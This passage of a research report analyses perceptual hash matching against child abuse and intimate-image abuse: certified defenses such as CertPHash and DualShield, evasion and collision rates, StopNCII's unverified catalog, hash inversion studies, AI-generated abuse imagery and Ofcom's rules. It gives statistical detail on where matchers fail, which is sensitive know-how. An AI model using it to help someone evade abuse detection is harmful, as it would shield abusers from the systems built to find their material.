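The main limit allowed every color value in a 64-by-64-pixel picture to change by up to 8 of 255 levels. Under that limit, the PhotoDNA version passed the evasion check for all 10,000 test photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A network trained on attacked pictures passed for 0.01% of the photographs. In separate tests with slightly larger changes, evasion attacks succeeded on 68.8% of pictures against that network and 1% against CertPHash.

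The proof against forged collisions is much narrower. The software works backward from each hash to the set of pictures that could produce a matching one, then checks that the sets for different pictures do not overlap. This was too slow for large networks, so Yang and colleagues did it only for small images of handwritten digits, and about 95% passed. For photographs, they only tested attacks, altering portraits to match the hashes of explicit images. None of the forgeries succeeded at 8 levels, but 21% did at 32.

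The evasion proofs also depend on loose thresholds, 1,800 for PhotoDNA and 90 bits for PDQ. The same networks might fail the check at the stricter thresholds that services need in order to avoid false alarms.

### What CertPHash gives up

CertPHash loses no ordinary accuracy by Yang and colleagues' own measure, which estimates how often a true copy is closer to the original than an unrelated picture is, averaged over 16 kinds of edit. CertPHash scored 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. Training took about six hours on one graphics card, five times as long as for an ordinary network, but matching requires no extra computation.

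However, that score does not depend on a threshold, and it is too coarse to detect the rare false matches that matter with a large catalog. Jiang, Sun and colleagues, who propose a rival method in *RD-PHash*, found a serious loss of entropy in the bits of the PDQ version. A bit's entropy is 1 if it splits a set of pictures evenly and 0 if it is the same for all of them. PDQ averaged 1.00, while CertPHash averaged 0.50 or 0.43, depending on the strength of the training. CertPHash also coped less well than PDQ with changes in brightness and contrast.

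Low entropy brings unrelated pictures closer together. If a bit is 1 for a share p of pictures, two random pictures differ in that bit with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half the bit's entropy. With 256 bits and an average entropy of 0.50, unrelated pictures therefore differ in at most

256 × 0.50 / 2 = 64 bits

on average, compared with about 128 for PDQ. At the 90-bit threshold in the evasion proofs, such a hash would probably match most unrelated photographs.

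Sun and colleagues' tests support the same conclusion. They counted two hashes as a match if at most 20% of the bits differed, and the PDQ version of CertPHash matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs they tried. A proof that this version resists evasion is worthless if it flags everything. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, a catalog of 100 entries would flag almost every innocent picture, although this version might do better with PhotoDNA's own distance measure.

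### How DualShield decides a match

DualShield, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, protects an existing hash without retraining it. The protection begins before a picture is published, when a program changes each color value by at most 16 levels so that noisy and slightly altered copies will match the picture more reliably, without making unrelated pictures match. The service publishes this "hardened" picture and uses it as the reference, so later copies start from the hardened version.

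When someone uploads a picture, the matcher adds random noise to both the upload and the reference, hashes them and records whether they match. It repeats this with fresh noise and takes the majority result. A tiny, carefully chosen change can defeat a single comparison, but it is unlikely to defeat most of the noisy ones.

The size of the guarantee follows from the share p of noisy comparisons that match:

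R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a share p of a normal distribution. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.32.

In the worst case for the defender, the matching region ends at a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy versions are on the matching side, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the image. Shifting the image by less than that leaves more than half of the noisy versions on the matching side, so the majority result doesn't change.

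DualShield estimates p from 5,000 comparisons and uses the lowest value plausible at 99.9% confidence. If all 5,000 match, that value is 0.001^(1/5000), or about 0.9986. Sun and colleagues set σ to 0.10, which gives a radius of R = 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes they tested averaged exactly this radius, so the result reflects the number of comparisons more than any difference between the hashes. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take more than 6 billion comparisons per pair of pictures.

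### How well DualShield stopped attacks

Sun and colleagues tested eight neural hashes, including NeuralHash, DINOHash and both versions of CertPHash, but not PhotoDNA or PDQ themselves. They attacked 100 pictures each from ImageNet, COCO and a set generated by the image model Stable Diffusion. The table shows results averaged over three sizes of change. It also gives averages without the two CertPHash versions, because they matched so many unrelated pictures.

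| Protection | White-box evasion, all eight | White-box evasion, without CertPHash | Black-box evasion, all eight | Black-box evasion, without CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 100% | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| Noisy comparisons only | 43.8% | 58.4% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| Noisy comparisons and hardening | 11.8% | 15.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Hardening produced most of the gain against black-box attacks. With both protections, white-box attacks on the eight hashes succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest size of change, 4.6% at the middle size and 30.8% at the largest, which shifted a typical color value by about 52 levels and badly damaged the pictures.

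Apart from the CertPHash versions, none of the protected hashes matched more than 0.3% of unrelated pairs. But 2,000 pairs are too few to show that a hash is safe for a large catalog. Even if a hash matched none of them, its true false-match rate could still be about one in 700.

DualShield also made some hashes worse at recognizing pictures after ordinary edits. SSCD, a network built for copy detection, originally missed 2% of pictures cropped to 90% of each side, but missed 79% with DualShield. For pictures rotated by two degrees, its miss rate rose from 1.3% to 69%. NeuralHash originally missed none of the cropped pictures, but missed 27% with DualShield. People crop pictures far more often than they run white-box attacks, so for these two hashes the protection could reduce the number of copies a service catches.

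The method requires a lot of computation. Each certified decision takes 5,100 noisy comparisons, including 100 to find the majority, and each comparison requires hashing two pictures. Sun and colleagues give no running times and leave reducing the computation to future work. A service could skip the proof and use only the first 100 comparisons, but even that would be impractical for every entry in a large catalog. An ordinary search could pick out a few candidates first, but an evasive picture might then never reach the noisy comparisons, because its plain hash is far from the original's.

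### How small the certified changes are

The certified radius of 0.3 is tiny for the pictures in these tests. Each has 512 × 512 pixels with three color values, or 786,432 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a change of size 0.3 alters each number by

0.3 / √786,432 ≈ 0.00034,

or about 0.09 of one level out of 255. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the picture would erase the change. An attacker could instead change about 5,850 of the numbers by one level each, which nobody would notice.

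The smallest attacks in the tests were over 130 times larger than DualShield's certified radius, so the certified guarantee doesn't cover them. DualShield's low evasion rates are only test results, and a better attack could evade it more often. CertPHash's certified limit, a change of 8 levels in every color value, is about 90 times larger per value, but its high rate of false matches in Sun and colleagues' tests takes away much of that advantage.

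Neither proof covers crops, rotations or redrawn pictures. Even a slight crop moves every edge in the picture, which changes the pixel values by far more than either proof's limit.

### Which pictures a service can harden

Hardening cannot protect abuse images already in circulation, because an evader can start from an unhardened copy. Only the noisy comparisons would help with those images, and they are much weaker without hardening. When NeuralHash was protected by noisy comparisons alone, white-box attacks still evaded it with 44% of pictures at the smallest size of change and 76% at the middle size.

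Noisy comparisons are also hard to use with existing catalogs. DualShield adds fresh noise to the reference image, so the matcher needs the image itself, but companies receive only hashes of illegal images. The catalog's maintainer could hash noisy copies in advance, or the matcher could add noise only to the upload, but Sun and colleagues did not test either option.

An AI service is better placed to harden images because it controls them until it releases them. Singhi and colleagues propose that such services register hashes of the images they generate. If a service also hardened the images, the registered hash of any later found to be harmful would be harder to evade. The service would have to harden every image, since it cannot know which ones people will misuse, and each takes 200 rounds of adjustment. The changes are sometimes visible, particularly in textures. Hardening would not cover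 images from open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

### Simpler defenses

Operators can also keep a hash function secret. Jain and colleagues doubt that a secret variant of a known design would stop their attack, which needs only the hashes the function returns. If a service ran PDQ with its own wave patterns, the attack would adapt, and the hash would probably get worse at recognizing edited copies because the standard patterns capture the most important features. Secrecy is more useful on a server that returns no hashes, but it doesn't prevent accidental matches.

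Jiang and colleagues suggest a change to PDQ that does not rely on secrecy. Most of PDQ's 256 weights are close to the median, so a small change to the picture can flip their bits, while a few weights are very large. Mixing the weights in fixed random proportions spreads them more evenly. In tests on 400 pictures, attacks flipped up to 71% fewer bits after this change, which also helped against attackers who knew the proportions. The method has no proof yet. As with any new hash, catalog keepers would have to hash their pictures again.

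Another option is to randomize the hash. The random bit flips that Madden and colleagues tested on PhotoDNA also reduced the best attack's success rate against NeuralHash from 28% to 2%. But if the flips change each time the picture is hashed, an attacker can average them out by hashing it repeatedly. An attacker with a copy of the original hash function can avoid them.

A second hash helps against forged matches only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* illustrates this with a second hash computed from the first. The two hashes look different, but any pictures that collide in the first also collide in the second. The post guesses that Apple's secret server-side hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features, and suggests that Apple publish how often the two produced the same false matches.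 Shared errors also limit how much a second hash helps with ordinary edits. If two hashes each miss 20% of copies independently, only 4% of copies escape both. But PDQ and PhotoDNA both fail on crops, so using both recovers few cropped copies.

Limits on queries protect some hashes much better than others. Sun and colleagues allowed their black-box attacker 1,500 queries per picture and gave it a similarity score after each one. Without DualShield, the attacks evaded SSCD 73% of the time and ViT2Hash, another neural hash, 2% of the time. But limits apply per account, so someone with 100 accounts can make 1,500 queries by sending 15 from each.

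## StopNCII: hashes of intimate images supplied by victims

StopNCII is a free service that lets adults add hashes of their own intimate images to a catalog, so that participating platforms can block copies. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images, meaning nude or sexual pictures shared without the permission of the person shown. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, developed the service with Meta and runs it. Victims choose the entries in this catalog, whereas police forces, charities and companies choose those in the catalogs described so far.

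A user selects a picture, and a program on the user's device computes its hash. Only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII passes it to the participating platforms, which compare it with new uploads. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, if an upload matches, the platform checks the picture against its own rules before acting. The user gets a case number and a PIN, and can delete the original picture afterwards.

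The service can therefore block a picture before it appears online, which helps people who are being blackmailed. With ordinary reporting, a victim has to wait until the picture is published, find it and report it to each platform separately.

By November 2025, StopNCII had handled more than 785,000 cases and was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). About 15 platforms took part that autumn, and Bluesky was among the latest to join. The case and image totals count victims' submissions rather than images blocked by platforms, so they do not measure how well the matching works.

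StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs but MD5, a cryptographic hash, for videos, so a trimmed or re-compressed video no longer matches. The *FAQ* suggests also hashing a few screenshots of a video, which may match its thumbnail but not the video itself. It also warns that a crop or a filter can prevent a photograph from matching, so the victim has to hash the edited version separately. StopNCII does not cover encrypted messaging services.

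### Entries that nobody checks

The IWF's *All-time hash data* reports 3,224,085 verified hashes. StopNCII's catalog is more than 60% as large, but nobody at StopNCII has seen any of the images its hashes were made from.

According to SWGfL's *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, users must be the person in the picture, must have been an adult when it was taken, and must have the file. StopNCII cannot check any of this without seeing the picture. It does not require a name or email address, and it keeps IP addresses for up to 30 days without linking them to cases. This protects victims but also makes it hard to stop someone who submits false entries.

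Someone could submit a harmless photograph by mistake, or submit a news picture to suppress it. A false entry requires no technical skill, unlike a forged collision, because the submitter doesn't have to alter the image.

Platforms can catch such an entry by reviewing matches if the picture is plainly not intimate. Review works much less well for nude pictures that the subject published willingly. A rival could submit an adult performer's photographs, and a reviewer could not tell from them whether the performer had consented to publication. Ofcom tells providers to consider a user's possible loss of income when deciding how many matches people should review, but a reviewer would still need information from outside the picture to judge consent.

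Ofcom recommends that a provider review the first match with an unverified hash, and do so again whenever it changes the configuration of its perceptual matcher. Repeating the review is sensible because a looser threshold can match pictures that no reviewer has seen. But one review is weak evidence about later matches. Even if the first match is a true copy, a later one may be an unrelated picture with a similar composition, and a provider that trusts its matcher may remove it automatically.

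Providers should also take reasonable steps to get wrong hashes removed from any database they use. If a reviewer finds that a matched picture is harmless, the provider can conclude that the catalog entry is wrong only if it reasonably believes that the two hashes are identical. For example, a beach photograph might match an entry whose PDQ hash differs from the photograph's by 28 bits. The entry may be an intimate image with a similar layout, in which case deleting its hash would leave a victim unprotected.

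People outside the platforms have less power to correct the catalog. StopNCII says it cannot remove hashes on request, so only someone with the case number and PIN can withdraw them. Someone whose lawful picture was submitted by a stranger therefore has to rely on the platforms to notice.

### What researchers recovered from hashes

NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) showed that NCMEC went too far when it assured users on the service's website that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash.

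They confirmed that Take It Down uses PDQ, as StopNCII does. They then tried to invert hashes from PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple hash similar to Ofcom's five-by-five example. The attacker had a hash, knew which function had produced it, and used a generative model to create an image from it. They worked only with celebrity portraits. A graphics card from 2015 was powerful enough for the attack.

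The reconstructions often showed the person's hair color and length, the shape of the face and some of the background. The researchers judged the reconstructions from PhotoDNA the best, followed by those from aHash or PDQ. PhotoDNA has the longest hash, so it may preserve the most information.

To measure quality, they hashed each reconstruction and its original, then calculated the share of bits that agreed. The table gives the averages.

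| Hash the attacker had | Agreement measured with aHash | Measured with PDQ | Measured with NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% |

These percentages overstate the quality of the reconstructions. Two random strings of bits agree in about half of their positions, but Hawkes and colleagues interpret a score of 50% as recovering half of the picture's features. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes differed from the originals in an average of about 116 of 256 bits when measured with PDQ, while chance alone would give 128. The closest reconstruction in the study, which came from a PhotoDNA hash, differed in 70 bits. At the usual threshold of 31, PDQ would not have matched any of the reconstructions to its original.

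The aHash scores are higher, but portraits tend to share a composition, and the researchers do not report how closely two unrelated portraits agree.

A reconstruction can also look more revealing than it is. A PDQ hash has 256 bits, far too few to describe a face in detail, so the model fills in the rest from the faces it was trained on. The result may be a convincing picture of somebody else. Hawkes and colleagues did not test whether viewers could identify the people.

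Even so, hair, pose and background could be enough for an acquaintance to guess who a picture shows. Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes and say this disproves the designer's claim that the hash is irreversible. Future attacks may recover more, because the reconstructions from PDQ hashes mostly failed to reproduce the hashes they came from, so the model had left much of the available information unused. But intimate pictures vary more in pose and framing than portraits do, which would probably make them harder to reconstruct.

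A leaked catalog would also create a simpler risk that doesn't depend on reconstructing images from hashes. Anyone who already had a picture could compute its hash and look for it in the catalog. An abusive former partner could learn this way that the victim had reported the picture.

### Keeping unmatched hashes secret

Hawkes and colleagues recommend that these services use private set intersection, as Apple planned to do on its phones. A platform would then learn a submitted hash only if it matched a picture the platform already held.

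They knew of no existing protocol that fits this setting, in which a large platform stores billions of pictures, victims submit comparatively few hashes, and an organization such as NCMEC acts as an intermediary. Standard protocols also find only identical entries, so they would miss many edited copies.

The random bit flips that Madden and colleagues proposed are another option, but they leave PDQ little room for ordinary edits.

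Until services have better protection, Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit only pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to expect on a participating platform soon. This is sound advice for someone considering hashing a whole private collection as a precaution. A blackmail victim already has serious reason to expect publication, which is a much more immediate threat than someone obtaining the catalog and inverting a hash. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 but had received no reply when they published, and the website had not changed.

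### A new deepfake needs a new hash

StopNCII accepts deepfakes if the person shown has the file. The hash then blocks copies of that fake, including lightly edited ones. It does not block another fake of the same person in a different pose or setting, because the layout differs. An abuser can generate new pictures quickly, but the victim has to find, save and hash each one, and can submit at most 20 hashes at a time.

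Fakes made from the same source picture are a partial exception. If someone pastes different faces onto one pornographic photograph, most of the layout stays the same, and the hashes may be close enough to match. The hash supplied by one victim could then match fakes of other people. It could also match the original photograph, which may be lawful, much as PDQ wrongly matched phone cases that had the same artwork.

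Platforms can catalog fakes that victims have never seen. Under Ofcom's code, a provider that finds an uncataloged abusive image should take reasonable steps to add its hash to the databases it uses. SWGfL also wants platforms to share hashes of the images they take down, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre. Sharing would reduce the work for victims, although platforms would still have to add each image individually.

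The British regulator Ofcom recommends in *Additional Safety Measures* (2026) that certain services use tools to detect uncataloged CSAM, but its measure on intimate images covers only known pictures. A classifier could detect nudity in a new deepfake, but not whether the person shown had consented. Parliament has decided to outlaw making or supplying AI tools that can create intimate images, according to Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026).

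### Ofcom's evidence and the measure in force

In that statement, published on May 18, Ofcom says the evidence suggests that hash matching is effective against intimate image abuse. It expects wider use to reduce the abuse materially, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* acknowledges a lack of robust quantitative evidence and adds that Ofcom gave significant weight to psychological and social harms that are hard to measure in money.

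Ofcom wants providers to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. This standard covers the database but not the share of edited copies a matcher must catch, so a service could meet it and still miss every cropped picture.

About 50 respondents commented on the proposal, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports broad support. Some worried that unverified hashes would flag content that was not intimate image abuse. The final measure still allows unverified databases, but it includes reviewing first matches and removing wrong hashes. Ofcom's draft guidance also calls for more human review when a service uses unverified hashes and doesn't verify the content by other means. These safeguards should filter out most harmless photographs, but not nude pictures published with consent.

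In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, survivors said that victims would still have to search the internet for their own pictures. Ofcom replied that a victim would need to report an image only once. That is true of close copies on services that use the database, but a cropped copy or a new deepfake may need another report.

The measure came into force on September 30, 2026. It applies to large services at medium risk of intimate image abuse, and to services at high risk if they are pornography sites or file-sharing services, or have more than 700,000 monthly British users. It covers only content that users share publicly. Providers should also check the pictures already on their services, which can catch old copies that a check at upload would miss.

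According to Ofcom (2026), a provider without hash matching must prove that its own methods are equally effective. Breaches of the underlying duties can bring fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by late October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII, while others had blocked British visitors, which leaves a victim's pictures visible in other countries.

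### "Identical copies" in American law

Since May 2026, the American Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Britain is introducing a 48-hour limit too, and Ofcom plans to consult on it by the end of 2026.

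The act does not define "identical". On the strictest reading, it means files that match bit for bit, so a cryptographic hash would be enough and a re-saved copy would not count. A broader reading would include any copy that looks the same, which requires a perceptual hash. Even this reading would probably exclude a cropped copy or one with a caption across it, and a new deepfake would certainly need a new request. The word "known" could narrow the duty further if it covers only copies the platform is already aware of.

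Ofcom's measure goes further for photographs by recommending perceptual hashing and checks on new uploads. The difference is smaller for videos, because the code accepts cryptographic hashes when a database does not support perceptual video matching, and StopNCII's does not. A service that follows the code using StopNCII's catalog can therefore miss a video if someone has cut one second from it.

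## AI-generated child abuse images and the limits of known-image catalogs

Image generators normally start each picture from fresh random numbers, so the same request produces a different picture every time. No catalog contains one of these pictures when it is first shared. StopNCII has the same problem with deepfakes, but services looking for CSAM can also use a classifier to flag uncataloged pictures. The classifier needs no information from outside the image because CSAM is illegal whether or not anyone consented to it.

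Matching against catalogs still detects some AI-generated abuse images. Detection depends on whether a child-protection organization has already found the image or the one it was made from.

### Cataloged, edited and new images

An AI image that has already been found and hashed can be matched like any photograph. British law treats AI images that look like real photographs as photographs, and the IWF adds them to its hash list, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. In the United States, NCMEC offers companies a list of generative-AI CSAM as well as its lists of known CSAM and exploitative content, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. PDQ and PhotoDNA work the same way whether a camera or a model produced the picture, so they should have the same strengths and weaknesses on AI images as on photographs.

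The value of a catalog entry depends on how often people share the picture. If c copies appear in total and the hash enters the catalog after the first d of them, the share that a matcher can catch is at most

1 − d/c.

If people post a picture 100 times and its hash is added to the catalog after the tenth, matching can catch at most 90% of the posts. It can't catch a picture that is posted only once. Someone with a generator can keep the number of posts per picture low by making new pictures instead of re-sharing old ones.

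If an AI edit of a cataloged image leaves most of the layout alone, its hash may stay within the matching threshold, but it probably won't if the model redraws the whole scene. The closest measured evidence is Kazempourradi and colleagues' logo test, in which PDQ found the original just under half the time. A natural-looking edit the same size as the logo would probably change the hash less, but many edits are larger. A service should check for such matches but can't rely on them.

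When someone turns an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image, the catalog contains neither version, because the original was lawful. The child may be the first person able to supply a copy. Report Remove, a British service, lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. IWF analysts assess the reported images, which protects against the false entries that StopNCII cannot rule out.

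A wholly new image matches a catalog entry only by chance, as any unrelated picture might. Loosening the matching threshold to catch such images would flag harmless pictures at nearly the same rate.

### Known images in the LAION-5B training set

Matching works much better on training data than on generated pictures, because developers collect much of that data from the web, where people keep re-posting old images. The best-known dataset of this kind is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion image links and captions that LAION, a German nonprofit, published in 2022. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

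*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a December 2023 report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported known CSAM in the list. Thiel used safety scores supplied with the dataset to select pictures likely to be a problem, then had them checked with PhotoDNA. He also used embeddings and a classifier to look for related images that PhotoDNA had missed. The report counted 3,226 suspected entries, about 1,000 of which outside organizations had confirmed.

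That is about one suspected entry per 1.8 million links. Even a matcher with a false-match rate of one in a million would have wrongly flagged about 5,850 pictures on the whole list, more than the number of suspected entries. Thiel avoided most of those errors by selecting likely candidates first, but this left any abuse image with a low safety score unchecked. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working by then and PhotoDNA could not recognize uncataloged images.

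LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations. The new version protects developers who train on it, but it cannot change models already trained on the old one.

### What AI developers match

OpenAI compares uploads with hashes from a library vetted by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and with images that its child-safety team has flagged, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Once the team flags a new image, matching can catch it if someone uploads it again. OpenAI also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to find uncataloged abuse images. It removes CSAM from its training data, but doesn't specify whether it uses matching to find that material.

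Runway, an American company that makes AI video generators, filters its training data with hash matching, child-safety classifiers and a language model, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). It also compares everything users provide with databases of known CSAM, and uses a separate classifier to look for CSAM that isn't in them.

Neither company mentions matching its models' outputs against catalogs of known images. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers, monitoring and human review to catch attempts to bypass those refusals. Runway uses classifiers to detect attempts to create abuse images. Not matching outputs is reasonable, because a newly generated picture will seldom be a copy of anything in a catalog. The main exception is a light edit of an uploaded abuse image, and the check on uploads should already have stopped the original.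 Output matching could also catch a near-exact copy of a training image, but removing known images before training addresses that risk earlier.

In 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google and Stability AI committed to Thorn's principles for generative AI, which Runway also follows. The principles call for removing abuse material from training data but do not specify how, so a company's commitment does not show whether it checks training data, uploads or outputs against catalogs of known images.

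Google also supplies detection tools to other companies, and OpenAI recommends two of them in a guide for developers: YouTube's matcher for known abuse videos, and a classifier that ranks images and videos by how urgently people should review them. OpenAI also warns in the guide that its own general moderation tool is no substitute for CSAM detection. The tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so it does not check uploaded images for such content.

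### What developers' reports to NCMEC count

According to McDowell, Runway sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. Staff reviewed all flagged content by hand, and the company reported what they confirmed. The total doesn't separate uploads from attempts to generate images, or known images from new ones.

Amazon reported more than 2,000 times as many items in the same year, but nearly all of them were false matches from its scan of training data. OpenAI reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads, so some of its reports may involve no image. Comparing these companies' totals would show little about how much abuse material their models produce.

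Better statistics would separately count known images in training data, known images that users uploaded, new images that users uploaded, and images or requests that came from using the model. Only the last category is directly relevant to what the model can be made to do. A large number of known uploads may only mean that the company has a good matcher and many users.

### How many AI images the IWF has found

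The IWF's figures are more useful because its analysts assess each item. In 2025 they identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

| Period | AI images | AI videos | Total |
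|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,030 | 13 | About 7,040 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included | Not available |

The 2024 total in the table is 8,029 / 1.14, and the 2024 image count is that total minus the 13 videos. If the IWF counted the same categories in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025, and videos accounted for all of the growth in the total.

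The most widely reported figure is the 6,310 images found in the first half of 2026, which news coverage described as 40% more than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the half-year figure is about 10% below the total for all of 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will still end with about 12,600 images, roughly 80% more than in 2024.

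The 2026 figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so it leaves out videos, the kind of material that grew fastest in 2025. Videos are also harder to match than still images, as the Christchurch case showed.

All these numbers are counts of what analysts found, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked, as the IWF acknowledges. They are not estimates of how many AI images exist, and they do not include images that people make and keep on their own computers.

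The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) describes AI material as a relatively small proportion of reports, with volumes rising steadily. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Dividing the 8,029 AI items by that number would not give AI's share, because one report can cover many images.

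Known-image matching therefore remains useful for most of the material the IWF handles. Adding AI images to the catalogs also reduces accuracy only slightly. The 6,310 images from early 2026 would enlarge the IWF's list of more than 3.2 million hashes by about 0.2%, and should increase false matches by about the same proportion. The difficulty is finding each image before people stop sharing it.

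### Classifiers for uncataloged images

A classifier can flag an AI-generated image the first time anyone uploads it. There is little published evidence of how accurately classifiers do this. According to the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its proposed law on CSAM, at one setting of Thorn's classifier, 99.9% of the images it flagged were CSAM, and it found 80% of the CSAM in the test data. These figures appear to come from Thorn's own tests. They also predate the recent growth in realistic AI images, so the classifier may perform differently on those.

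The 99.9% figure measures precision, which depends heavily on how common abuse images were in the test. If half of a 10,000-image test set were CSAM, the classifier would have found 4,000 of the 5,000 abuse images and wrongly flagged about four of the 5,000 innocent ones, or one in 1,250.

Suppose a service receives 100 million uploads a day, of which 100 are CSAM. At the same error rates, the classifier would find 80 of them and flag about 80,000 innocent pictures, so only 0.1% of its flags would be correct.

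If abuse images instead made up 1% of the test images, a precision of 99.9% would mean wrongly flagging about one innocent picture in 124,000. The service would have about 800 false alarms a day, and 9% of its flags would be correct. A published precision figure is therefore hard to use without knowing the makeup of the test set. The false-alarm rate on ordinary uploads would be more informative.

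By contrast, a matcher that wrongly flags one picture in a million would raise 100 false alarms a day on the same service, but it would find none of the new images. Finding those images means accepting the extra false alarms.

A service has to decide whether reviewers or users bear the burden of false alarms. If reviewers check every flag at 30 seconds per picture, 80,000 false alarms a day would take about 670 hours to review, while 800 would take less than seven. If the service acts without review, innocent users may lose their accounts or be reported to the police. OpenAI immediately bans the accounts involved when its child-safety team reports CSAM, so the team's judgment is important.

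Google's approach ranks images by priority, so reviewers can start with those most likely to be CSAM and stop when too few of the remaining flags are correct. Any CSAM among the images they don't reach is still missed, and a service has to count it when reporting the classifier's recall.

Matching can also reduce the human review a classifier requires. Once reviewers confirm that a new image shows abuse, the service can hash it and the matcher will catch close copies, so reviewers may need to judge a picture only once even if people upload it 100 times. A second catalog of reviewed innocent pictures could stop a classifier from repeatedly flagging the same popular photograph, but its matching threshold would have to be strict, or the service might let through an abuse image with a similar layout.

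Independent testing is difficult because possessing CSAM is illegal. OpenAI says US law prevents it from testing its models' safeguards with simulated CSAM, and it supports legislation to protect responsible testing. Outsiders face the same barrier, so most must rely on companies' own figures. Police forces and organizations such as NCMEC and the IWF hold the necessary images lawfully and could run a classifier on them without releasing any. To measure false alarms, they would also need a large sample of ordinary uploads, including family photographs.

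In May 2026, Ofcom advised the British government on accuracy standards for tools it can order companies to use. It favored accrediting tools through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The legal concern is understandable, but any problem with the makeup of a developer's test data would also affect an audit that relies on it.

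### Ofcom's measures of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Ofcom announced wider hash matching for CSAM and, for the first time, recommended tools to find images that nobody has cataloged. *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) presents these measures as part of stronger rules for sites and apps.

The wider matching particularly affects pornography services. The measure on uncataloged images targets file-sharing services and the largest social networks. Two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, had already adopted perceptual hash matching for known images after Ofcom raised serious concerns about their compliance, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*.

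The IWF welcomed both parts of the decision. In the government's announcement, the IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, called hash matching "tried and trusted" and said that services would now be responsible for helping to stop the spread of unknown CSAM. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said that platforms can remove a match without anyone having to see it first. Removing an image unseen can be reasonable when it closely matches a verified hash, but would be much riskier when a classifier flags it, because nobody has looked at that image before.

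Smith objected to Ofcom's original proposals, arguing that automated tools can analyze only a post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while guilt may depend on facts found elsewhere. This objection is weaker for CSAM than for fraud, where an honest offer and a dishonest one may look the same. Smith also warned that tuning a tool to catch more illegal content usually produces more false positives, which applies to both CSAM and fraud.

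Ofcom partly accepted this distinction. Its June 2025 proposals also covered fraud and content that encourages suicide, but Martin reports that it dropped the plan to detect fraud automatically. Ofcom's confidence in tools for CSAM images would be easier to assess if the regulator published the false-alarm rates it relied on.

Experts also raised privacy concerns, warning that the proposals could set a dangerous precedent while doing "little to protect children", according to TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*. Ofcom replied that it was not recommending such tools for analyzing private communications or their metadata. In the final version, tools for uncataloged images apply only to content that users share publicly. This addresses much of the privacy objection, but it also means the tools will not find new abuse images sent in private messages.

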